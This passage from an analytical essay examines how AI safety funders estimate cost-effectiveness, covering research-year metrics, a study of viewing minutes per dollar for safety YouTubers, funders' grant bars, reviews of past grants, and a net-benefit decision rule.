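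A small change in a guess can reverse the sign of the expected effect. If the potential harm is twice as large as the potential benefit, a project has positive expected value only if the chance that its effect is good, assuming it has one, is above two-thirds. Rethink Priorities' 70% is just above that threshold, and 65% would be below it. If the harm and benefit are equally large, anything above 50% is enough.

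If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, a chance of harm below 50% lowers the estimate but leaves it positive. After reading the objections, the career calculator's author suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of staff lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises it by 10%, which gives an average reduction of 8% per doubling. Applying the 70% figure to NunoSempere's model means assuming a 30% chance that the community raised the risk by as much as it might have lowered it. The mean risk reduction then falls from 0.136 to 0.054 basis points per $1 million, and the cost rises from $7.4 million to $18 million per basis point. This change is small compared with the spread between the models.

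Safety work could also do more harm than good. A breakthrough that brought dangerous AI forward by a year could outweigh the benefits of many modest safety results. Overlooking this harm would distort the estimates for many grants at once. If publishing safety research mostly helps companies build stronger models, a funder can't avoid the mistake by spreading money over fifty such projects, because it applies to all of them.

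Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, raises a related objection to Jones's model. (The date on the slides must be wrong, because they discuss the 2025 paper.) Most proposals for making AI safer would also change how fast it develops, so a government can't choose its safety budget while treating AI progress as fixed. Lashkari also asks what a government should do if it doesn't trust any single probability. It could consider every probability it finds plausible and choose the policy with the best worst case.

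This worst-case rule can favor either more spending or none. If the government is unsure only how large the risk is, the worst case is a high risk, and it should spend more. If it is unsure whether spending raises or lowers the risk, the worst case is that the money makes things worse, and it should spend nothing. A funder who wants to be cautious about AI has to decide which uncertainty is more serious, and a value-per-dollar estimate that allows only positive effects leaves out the second.

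## AI safety estimates in research years and viewing time

Some evaluators count an intermediate result, such as research done or minutes of video watched, instead of estimating how much risk a project removes. J-PAL similarly reports the cost of an extra day of school attendance without estimating what that day is worth. Intermediate results should be easier to check than basis points of risk reduction, because other people can count viewers or look up what a researcher has published.

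### The quality-adjusted research year

In July 2023, modelers working for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published estimates for programs meant to draw people into safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers two events and a prize for working researchers, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers programs for students. Both measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must also be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which is the ability of AI models to withstand inputs designed to fool them.

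Other work counts for more or less than this. The modelers count an hour of a professor's time as ten hours and an hour from an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. They give research on trojans (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model) ten times the weight of adversarial robustness, and they give no weight to topics the Center considers of little use to safety. For each participant they calculate

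QARYs = type of researcher × ability × total over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The models do this with and without the program, take the difference for all participants, and divide its expected value by the expected cost. This is a ratio of means, so it avoids the averaging mistake.

| Program | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
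|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
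| Workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

A quality-adjusted research year (QARY) can be very different from a year of one person's work. Readers asked how one scientist could produce 84 QARYs in a year. The modelers had assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant, which multiply to 100, and had then made small reductions for time and productivity.

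### A $5,200 denominator

The social's estimated value per dollar is about 6,000 times that of the Atlas Fellowship, mostly because Atlas cost 1,700 times as much. The social's estimated benefit is only 3.5 times as large.

If the organizers of the social had overlooked $20,000 of costs, the social's figure would fall from 29,000 to about 6,000 (150 QARYs divided by $25,200). The same omission would lower the workshop's figure from 3,300 to about 2,800 and hardly change Atlas's. Such an omission is easy to imagine because the $5,200 covers the organizers' time and spending but not the attendees' time. Two hours each from 300 people, at $35 an hour, would come to $21,000.

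Even value per dollar, usually the safer ratio, is sensitive to overlooked costs when the known cost is this small. The social's $5,200 cost looks certain, but another $20,000, a trivial amount in most grants, would cut its value per dollar by four-fifths. The ranking is more robust, because both events would need about $70,000 of overlooked costs before the workshop matched the social's value per dollar.

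The Center's modelers found a similar weakness when they tested higher labor costs. They raised working hours by 78% and wages by 33%, which together multiply the cost of labor by about 2.4. If the social's fixed cost of $2,700 is all labor, it would rise to $6,400, more than the whole budget. The test keeps the budget fixed, so no money would be left for attendees and the benefit would fall to zero.

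A funder also can't buy 29,000 QARYs by spending $1 million on socials, because that would take about 190 socials and NeurIPS takes place once a year. The modelers say that socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes. The workshop's average QARYs per dollar also overstates what more money would buy. In the modelers' hypothetical cheaper version, awards cost $75,000 less and the workshop produces 110 fewer QARYs, out of 360. The last $75,000 therefore buys about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million, less than half the average.

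### The guesses behind the 150 research years

The published steps of the calculation for the social imply roughly

300 attendees × 2.2 × 0.053 × 4.3 years ≈ 150 QARYs

The average attendee counts as 2.2 research scientists, mainly because each professor counts as ten. The 0.053 is how much the social changes the relevance of an attendee's later research, where 1 would be a complete move from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness. The 4.3 years are what remains of a 60-year career after discounts for lower productivity, the chance of leaving AI and the lower value of later research. Multiplying the three figures gives half a QARY per average attendee. The modelers counted roughly everyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee.

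The 0.053 figure has the least evidence behind it. The modelers asked people who knew the programs what participants would have worked on with and without the programs, then adjusted the answers for consistency. They call this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommend comparing participants' publications before and after a program with those of similar researchers who did not take part. That comparison is feasible, unlike a test of how many basis points of risk a grant averted.

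The relevance weights are opinions about which research matters, so publication records can't test them. The modelers imagined a version of the Trojan Detection Challenge with $15,000 less in awards and a topic they considered 100 times, rather than 10 times, as relevant as adversarial robustness. The estimated value rose from 390 to 9,900 QARYs per $1 million. They estimate that results based on two plausible views about relevance could differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

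Timing matters nearly as much in comparisons between students and professionals. In the models, research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. Someone who thought it gained 20% a year instead, perhaps because better AI models will be available to study, would give about 26 times as much weight to work done eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD.

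The modelers describe their assumptions as "first-pass guesses", most of which they made second-hand after a moment's thought. They want the models to support decisions without determining them, and they warn that a program with a low figure may still belong in a portfolio. The organizers of Atlas were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modelers leaned toward optimism where they were unsure. One reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* asked which inputs came from evidence, such as feedback surveys, and which from the Center's own views. Another looked for the scientist's tenfold ability in the published code and found that every ability setting was equal to one.

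### Minutes of video per dollar

In September 2025, Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, and Marcus Abramovitch, who allocates some of its money, tried a unit that depends more on public data. Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how much viewing time AI safety channels produce per dollar. They chose video because its output is public and easier to measure than that of policy work or technical research. Their formula is

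adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three factors are counts or estimates of counts, and the other three are judgments about quality. One rates the audience. An audience drawn at random from the whole world scores 1, and an audience of only the US president might score a billion. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear.

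Good channels got 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, Chen and Abramovitch calculated that paying people the average world income to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience.

Abramovitch gives 0.1 to 100 as the normal range for audience and 0.01 to 10 for fidelity. The product of those two factors alone can differ by a factor of a million between channels. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience 12 points, partly because Miles was the first name that came up when Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Abramovitch met nearly all of them at a San Francisco workspace or a regular social gathering, and accepts that this biased the sample.

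The study's value-per-dollar estimates can also have small denominators, because it subtracts a channel's revenue from its costs. The Cognitive Revolution podcast had spent about $500,000 and earned about $500,000, so its net cost would have been zero and its value per dollar infinite, like J-PAL's contract teachers. Abramovitch valued the host's time more highly, which raised the cost to $750,000 and the net cost to $250,000. If this adjustment had added $50,000 instead of $250,000, the podcast's value per dollar would have been five times as high. The podcast was one of the top two channels in the study, and Abramovitch acknowledges that its revenue "somewhat breaks" the formula.

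### Which corrections the evaluators accepted

The study drew 59 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it appeared as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. Several came from creators it had rated. The table includes their corrections and two others that Abramovitch had already received by email or message.

| Input | Study or first estimate | Correction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
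| AI Species, share of each video watched | 50% | 30% to 35% | Accepted; the creator then supplied full data |
| Rational Animations, total cost | About $3.5 million | $4.4 million | Accepted |
| Future of Life Institute podcast, views | 17 million | About 1 million | Agreed that the count covered the whole channel; put off the update |
| Michaël Trazzi's short clips, cost | $24,000 | $8,000 | Rejected; raised to $26,000 |
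| Trazzi's short clips, minutes per dollar | 18 | 389, later 160 | Did not dispute the new viewing time |
| Robert Miles, viewing time | 32 million minutes | 121 to 144 million | Not settled |
| Robert Miles, cost | $1 million | About $300,000 | Defended as including unpaid time |

Trazzi's correction was the largest. The study had underestimated viewing time for the clips about tenfold, and it had counted weeks of unpaid work before Trazzi's grant began as a cost. Abramovitch refused to drop those weeks, with good reason, because creators could otherwise look cost-effective by not paying themselves for a while. Trazzi accepted the resulting cost of $26,000. Dividing 4.15 million minutes by that cost gives about 160 minutes per dollar.

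The 160 is a raw figure, not adjusted for quality, and the 18 and the 389 probably are too. (Trazzi first described them as adjusted, but 389 minutes per dollar on 8,000 dollars comes to 3.1 million minutes, close to the actual viewing time.) The study gave the clips a quality score of about 0.1, which would turn 160 raw minutes into 16 adjusted ones. Trazzi first gave them a 2, then lowered it to 1 after another commenter objected that people scrolling through TikTok take in very little. A score of 1 would leave the figure at 160 and put the clips among the good channels. After the two sides had settled the counts, they still disagreed by a factor of ten because they judged quality differently.

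The study overstated the podcast's views per dollar by dividing all views on the institute's channel by the cost of the podcast alone, which it put at $500,000. Those views included about 12 million for three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Correcting the count lowers the podcast from about 35 views per dollar to 2. Miles's correction may contain the same kind of mistake. More than half of the higher viewing total comes from videos on another channel, Computerphile, and Miles added those minutes without adding any of Computerphile's production costs.

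These mistakes were as large as many in GiveWell's record, but people found most of them within days because each creator could check a published number against private data. However, creators have much more reason to report an undercount of their viewers than an overcount, and Trazzi, not the institute, pointed out the podcast's inflated count.

The choice of unit also affects the ranking. When another commenter used the study's original data to rank the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first by a factor of six. The commenter thought a viewer's hundredth minute matters much less than the first. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone takes action because of a one-minute video, and would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes.

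Comparing successful channels gives little evidence of what a new one would achieve. One commenter pointed out that an estimate for funding YouTube channels in general would have to include those that collapsed. AI in Context, which scored well, had released only one major video, and a member of its team expected the next to do worse.

### GiveWiki's discarded scores

The AI Safety GiveWiki, a website that ranks projects for donors, ran into the optimizer's curse in late 2023. Its organizers asked evaluators to score individual outputs, such as papers, interviews and events. There were too many outputs for the available evaluators, so only ten outputs received more than one evaluation and only two received more than two.

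Two organizations, AI Safety Support and AI Safety Events, scored far higher than the rest, based on evaluations by only one or two people. The organizers thought the optimizer's curse probably explained much of that lead, and they set the scores aside. They could have shrunk the scores toward the average instead, as BeerAdvocate did with its ratings, but with so few evaluations the result would have depended mostly on how much they chose to shrink them.

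They relied instead on credits that the evaluators had given to whole projects. FAR AI, a research organization, came first of 21 with 1,768 credits, AI Safety Events second with 1,457 and AI Safety Support fourth with 695. This only weakly confirms that the two early leaders deserved their scores, because the same small group gave the credits.

The discarded scores also included one evaluator's rating of the NeurIPS social as about 300 times as valuable as a reference video. The evaluator based this rating on a modeling effort that was almost certainly the Center for AI Safety's, so a donor who saw both a high GiveWiki score and the Center's estimate of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million could easily have mistaken them for two independent pieces of evidence.

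### Converting back to risk

A commenter on the YouTube study compared viewing minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, a number that matters only because nets prevent malaria. Trials have measured how many deaths nets prevent, so a funder can estimate how many lives a given number of nets will save, but nobody has measured how much a research year or a minute of video reduces the risk from AI.

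Abramovitch agrees that minutes are only a proxy, and that funders want people to think, change careers, protest or write to their governments. Minutes don't always predict those actions. According to Trazzi, a video by the small channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their representatives led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. A collaboration between a campaign group and the much larger Rational Animations produced far fewer. The Existential Risk Observatory, which promotes media coverage of AI risk, tries to measure changes in opinion with surveys. Its founder reports that 22% of people exposed to its material lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. This measure is closer than viewing time to what funders want, but it doesn't show whether the risk has fallen.

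The Center's modelers chose research years over basis points. Basis points would make different programs easier to compare, but using them requires strong assumptions about how research affects the outcome. Research years break down into parts that data can help estimate, and organizers get feedback on them sooner. The modelers concede that measuring in research years gives no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, and suggest that funders could set a fixed exchange rate between research years and other goods.

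QARYs leave out how much risk a year of research averts, and the social's estimated cost per basis point depends heavily on that rate. At $100,000 a year per researcher, the microdooms model with diminishing returns implies that one year of research averts about 0.1 basis points. If a QARY is worth the same, the social averted 15 basis points for $5,200, or about $350 per basis point. Few people would believe that a conference party reduced risk so cheaply, so either the 150 QARYs or the 0.1 basis points must be far too high. With the career calculator's original 0.75% chance of catastrophe, a year of research averts only about 0.0001 basis points, and the social's cost rises to about $330,000 per basis point.

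Funders can compare programs measured in the same unit without a conversion, but choosing between video and research requires an exchange rate between adjusted minutes and QARYs. At the study's average, $1 million spent on good channels buys 150 to 300 million adjusted minutes. The same money buys 170 QARYs if it pays scientists directly, so the two options are equally good if a QARY is worth about one or two million adjusted minutes. At the workshop's rate of 3,300 QARYs per $1 million, the break-even value would be only 45,000 to 90,000 minutes. Chen is more confident in the ranking of channels than in the value of an adjusted minute, and thought in hindsight that they might have asked grantmakers how much they would pay for one.

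Chen and Abramovitch had intended to extend the method to podcasts, books, training programs, policy work and research, so that donors could compare them. In April 2026, in a discussion of *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Chen wrote that Manifund had no further analyses planned but would love to see more.

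## How AI safety funders use such estimates when they decide

Large funders make most of their estimates in private, so outsiders have to rely on what the funders say about their methods. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund have each described how they choose AI safety grants, but these accounts don't show how well the grants turn out.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest of the three. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

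Coefficient also makes decisions faster than before. Investigations are shorter, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. It is hurrying because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and organizations need time to grow.

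Shorter investigations probably leave more error in each estimate, which makes the optimizer's curse worse. Coefficient says it removed steps especially for grants clearly above its bar. More research would seldom change those decisions if the grants are as good as they look, but the grants that look best are also the ones a funder is most likely to have overestimated.

### What the funders have published about their bars

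Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, which deals mostly with global health, gives a numerical bar. A grant should do about 2,000 times as much good as giving the same money to people who earn $50,000 a year, which is roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. A near-certain return of 3,000 times would pass, and so would a 10% chance of 30,000 times, because both have an expected return of 3,000 times. The rule thus compares expected effect with cost and avoids the mistake of averaging cost per unit of effect.

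Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes rough models as a tool for comparing a grant's expected benefits with its cost. One of Coefficient's examples is a portable scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimated the chance that the device would be accurate, that regulators would use it and that lead levels would then fall. They multiplied their best guesses and got 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, a return of about 6,500. The grant would still meet the bar for funding if that estimate were three times too high. Coefficient may skip the full calculation when a grant is very small or hard to model.

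Coefficient Giving also refers to a bar for AI safety, but has not published a number for it. In a discussion of a May 2026 hiring post, a member of its AI staff wrote that some organizations could use more money productively, but not above "our ROI [return on investment] bar on the current margin".

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained that Open Philanthropy had to raise its bar because good opportunities had multiplied while its assets had lost value. To set this earlier version of the bar, staff ranked past grants in tiers, worked out which tiers they could afford if the money was to last 20 to 50 years, and chose a cutoff largely by intuition.

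If a catastrophe cost each of eight billion people 40 years of healthy life, reducing its probability by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would save 32 million years on average. At the global health bar of $50 per year of healthy life, a funder could pay up to $1.6 billion for that reduction. An AI safety funder should pay much less if other projects can reduce the risk more cheaply.

A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, wrote in a reply to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that "we do use cost-effectiveness estimates". Longview's list of questions for each grant covers cost-effectiveness and what concrete predictions its staff would make. But Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, a review for the donor group Giving What We Can, found that Longview had no set measure of benefit and no defined threshold for funding. Longview ranked possible grants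 informally and funded the highest-ranked ones, while also considering whether to save the money.

In its defence, Longview said that keeping a measure and a bar up to date takes time it could spend finding and assessing grants, and that it makes few enough grants to compare them directly. Townsend found this persuasive. The report discloses a conflict of interest, which is that Giving What We Can had started the Longview fund being reviewed.

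The Long-Term Future Fund, which made mostly small grants to individuals and new projects, published the most explicit funding threshold. Its managers Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh explained in 2023 that one manager scored each application from −5 to +5 and others could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above the threshold. The threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 by August 2023, because applications had improved while donations had fallen.

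These scores don't measure value per dollar. Managers mainly tried to judge whether an application deserved funding, and scored it less precisely when the answer was obvious. A grant that scored 5 was therefore not necessarily twice as good as one that scored 2.5.

Zhang and Parikh illustrated the threshold with invented grants typical of different budgets. With only $100,000 for six months, the fund would still pay a computer science graduate $55,000 to spend a year looking for new ways that advanced models fail. With $10 million, it might also pay $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't find particularly important. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* later listed fictionalized versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Donors can learn from such examples what extra money would buy, but not how much risk it would avert.

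### Whether anyone has re-estimated past grants

None of the three funders appears to have published new value-per-dollar estimates for its past AI safety grants, as GiveWell has begun to do for its own grants. The most systematic check came from outside. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched online for the results of 23 grants. (This is the same forecaster who later modelled technical safety research under the name NunoSempere.)

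| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Between 48% and 74% of the grants met expectations, depending on what happened to the six that left little trace. Those six received more than a third of the money. Sempere did only a brief search for each grant and left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Follow-up on some of the quiet grantees turned up work that was unpublished or hard to find.

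Even a perfect count of successes would be a poor test of value per dollar, because the size of the few successes matters much more than their number. If each grant has a one-in-ten chance of a very large success, about nine in ten grants should fall short even when the estimates behind them are right.

Longview compared its forecasts with results only when it renewed a grant. Townsend checked one older grant using public information and found that the organization had done at least as well as Longview predicted, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

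Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* ranks the best of its past grants and estimates a tenfold return on one because the grantee later raised about $20 million from investors. Investment reflects commercial promise, but AI products that sell well may not reduce risk. Readers also can't learn much about Manifund's average grant from a list of its best ones.

Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund have openly discussed individual failures. In the discussion of *Review of past grants*, the main evaluator of a $100,000 grant for a video game about AI safety said the grant was bad in retrospect. A manager also wrote that better public reviews of past grants would be a top priority if time allowed. One commenter suggested spending 2% to 8% of the fund's budget on evaluation, but doubted that donors would like the idea.

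The fund is now closing. EA Funds, which ran it, says it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, so Sempere's review covers about 3% of those grants. Longview Philanthropy is also closing its public fund, the *Emerging Challenges Fund*, and has promised a final grant report.

EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and promises regular reports that include impact assessments. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* schedules an outside evaluation of it for early 2027. The new fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, so several early failures would not show that it chose badly.

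### The case for public estimates

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone had published estimates of how much $10 million given to a particular AI safety organization would reduce the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens, who builds cost-effectiveness models, answered in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that nobody could do this with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Rough estimates were possible, but readers would disagree about the inputs, and changing them would radically change the results. Dickens still thought such estimates were underrated and wanted people to work harder to quantify their beliefs.

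Abramovitch made a similar case when publishing the study of video channels. Funders might already do these calculations in private, but GiveWell's great strength was that anyone could examine its spreadsheets and change the numbers. Abramovitch thought cost-effectiveness should be one factor in funders' decisions, but did not think the study should cause large shifts in funding.

The best argument for publishing these estimates is that outsiders find mistakes in them. Trazzi found a tenfold error in the viewing time for his own clips, and GiveWell found the hundredfold deworming error only after obtaining the spreadsheet. Outsiders are less able to correct the guesses that matter most in AI safety, because nobody has data that would correct an estimate of how much a research program reduces the risk. Publishing these guesses can still reveal that two funders' figures differ by a factor of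 100.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had worked at GiveWell, listed several obstacles to such estimates. They soon go out of date, because research topics go in and out of fashion within a few years and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. There are probably fewer small donors to use them. Comparing AI safety with GiveWell's charities also raises hard philosophical questions, such as how much future people count.

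The first obstacle affects private judgement as much as published models, since a grantmaker's opinion of an organization also goes out of date after an election. With a written model, readers can at least see which input has changed. The philosophical questions matter much less to someone comparing two AI safety projects that would avert the same catastrophe. Zabel's point about donors is stronger, because a few large funders with their own staff control most of the money. Austin Chen added that those funders have little reason to publish, since they get money either way and publishing exposes them to criticism.

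Neel Nanda, another commenter, thought any estimate that ignored the deep disagreements in the field was doomed, and suggested stating a set of assumptions and then estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve if they were true. A funder could repeat this for several views and average the results.

A participant in the video game discussion, defending the Long-Term Future Fund, told donors who wanted GiveWell's level of rigour not to give to the fund, saying that nobody could offer such analysis for work on the long-term future. In the same comment, the participant gave a value-per-dollar estimate whose inputs readers can't check, suggesting that donors who chose global health instead would probably have an impact "multiple orders of magnitude smaller".

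### Judgement, ranking and feedback

The main alternative to a public model is to trust people who know the field. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund relied largely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. It attributes the fund's track record mostly to their judgement, which is why the new team is using a different name.

Experienced people can notice things that a cost-effectiveness model leaves out, such as whether an applicant is likely to finish the work. But judgement improves through feedback, and AI safety funders get little because nobody observes the catastrophes that a research grant prevented. A malaria funder, by contrast, can watch infection rates fall. Townsend notes that experts often disagree even about whether a grant does good or harm.

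Coefficient answers that its staff have spent more than a decade watching what their grants did or didn't achieve, often with private information. This experience probably helps them judge whether a team is competent or a project finished on time, but it is much weaker evidence about how much the project reduced the risk. A commenter on the hiring post thought Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for a public account of what had gone wrong.

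People may still disagree about a project's value after its outcome is public. Commenters in the video game discussion considered an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips, which attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody it had persuaded to work on AI safety and saw almost no lasting effect. Another knew several people who had learned about AI risk from the game and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000.

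Funders need to know less to compare projects than to estimate each one's effect. The Long-Term Future Fund will distribute much of its remaining money through the S-Process, which has distributed more than $100 million. Evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to trust and how much. Errors that all the projects share don't affect the ranking, but the optimizer's curse still does, and funders can't tell from a ranking whether even the top project is worth its cost.

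Ranking within one fund also doesn't help a donor choose between funds. Giving What We Can could not tell whether an extra dollar would do more good at Longview's fund or at the Long-Term Future Fund, so in 2023 it planned to split its money equally between them.

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) tries to compare different kinds of project by having forecasters estimate, for each one, the chance that by the end of 2028 a named outsider will take a costly public action that relies on the project's new work. For a campaign group, the action could be a member of parliament signing a public statement. For a group that builds tools for studying AI models, it could be a leading developer documenting the tools' use in an official evaluation.

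Evaluators can score these forecasts within a few years, so the method provides some of the missing feedback. But a signature and a safety test count equally, although one may reduce risk far more than the other. The question is also a poor fit for some work, such as running a shared workspace.

### A net-benefit rule for the $10 million grant

A funder that can name a price per basis point can use the health economists' net-benefit rule, which multiplies the expected effect by the price and subtracts the cost. The $10 million grant, with its 10% chance of averting 10 basis points, averts 1.009 on average. At the earlier price of $20 million per basis point, its expected net benefit in millions of dollars is

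20 × 1.009 − 10 ≈ 10.2

The grant passes by about $10.2 million. Its mean cost per basis point is about $900 million, 45 times the price, so a funder who relied on that average would reject the grant. The table shows what happens when only the chance of success changes.

| Chance of success | Expected basis points averted | Expected net benefit | Cost ÷ expected effect | Mean cost per basis point |
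|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.01 | $30.2 million | $5.0 million | $800 million |
| 10% | 1.01 | $10.2 million | $9.9 million | $900 million |
| 5% | 0.51 | $0.2 million | $19.6 million | $950 million |
| 3% | 0.31 | −$3.8 million | $32 million | $970 million |
| 1% | 0.11 | −$7.8 million | $91 million | $990 million |

The decision changes when the grant's chance of success is about 4.9%, where it averts half a basis point on average. Dividing cost by expected effect gives the same decision as this threshold in every row. A funder using the mean cost per basis point would reject the grant unless its chance of success was above 98%.

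The price per basis point matters as much as the probability of success. The grant would need an 18% chance of success at $5.4 million per basis point, the ambitious threshold in NunoSempere's model, but less than 1% at $100 million.

The rule also works when a project might do harm. Suppose failure added 0.2 basis points of risk instead of averting 0.01. The expected net benefit would fall to $6.4 million, and the grant would still pass. But its average cost per basis point would be −$45 million, which is meaningless.

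The rule can't show whether the 10% is right. The grant would fail the rule if either the chance of success or the size of the success were a little less than half the funder's estimate, and guesses in this field often vary by much more than that. Past results would help only if there were many. Among 23 similar grants, the number Sempere reviewed, a funder should expect about two successes if the true chance is 10% and about one if it is 5%. The funder would see no successes 9% of the time in the first case and 31% of the time in the second. To distinguish the two reliably, the funder would need roughly 150 grants and would have to be able to recognize a success.

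The rule doesn't remove the optimizer's curse either. Suppose every proposal a funder receives looks like this grant but has a true chance of success of 3%, so each would lose $3.8 million on average. If the funder's estimates of that chance are typically off by a factor of three in either direction, about a third of the proposals will pass. The funder will think those proposals have, on average, about a 12% chance of success and a net benefit of about $15 million. Shrinking each estimate toward the typical chance of success before applying the rule would prevent most of these mistakes, but a funder that has never re-estimated its past grants has little evidence of what that typical chance is.
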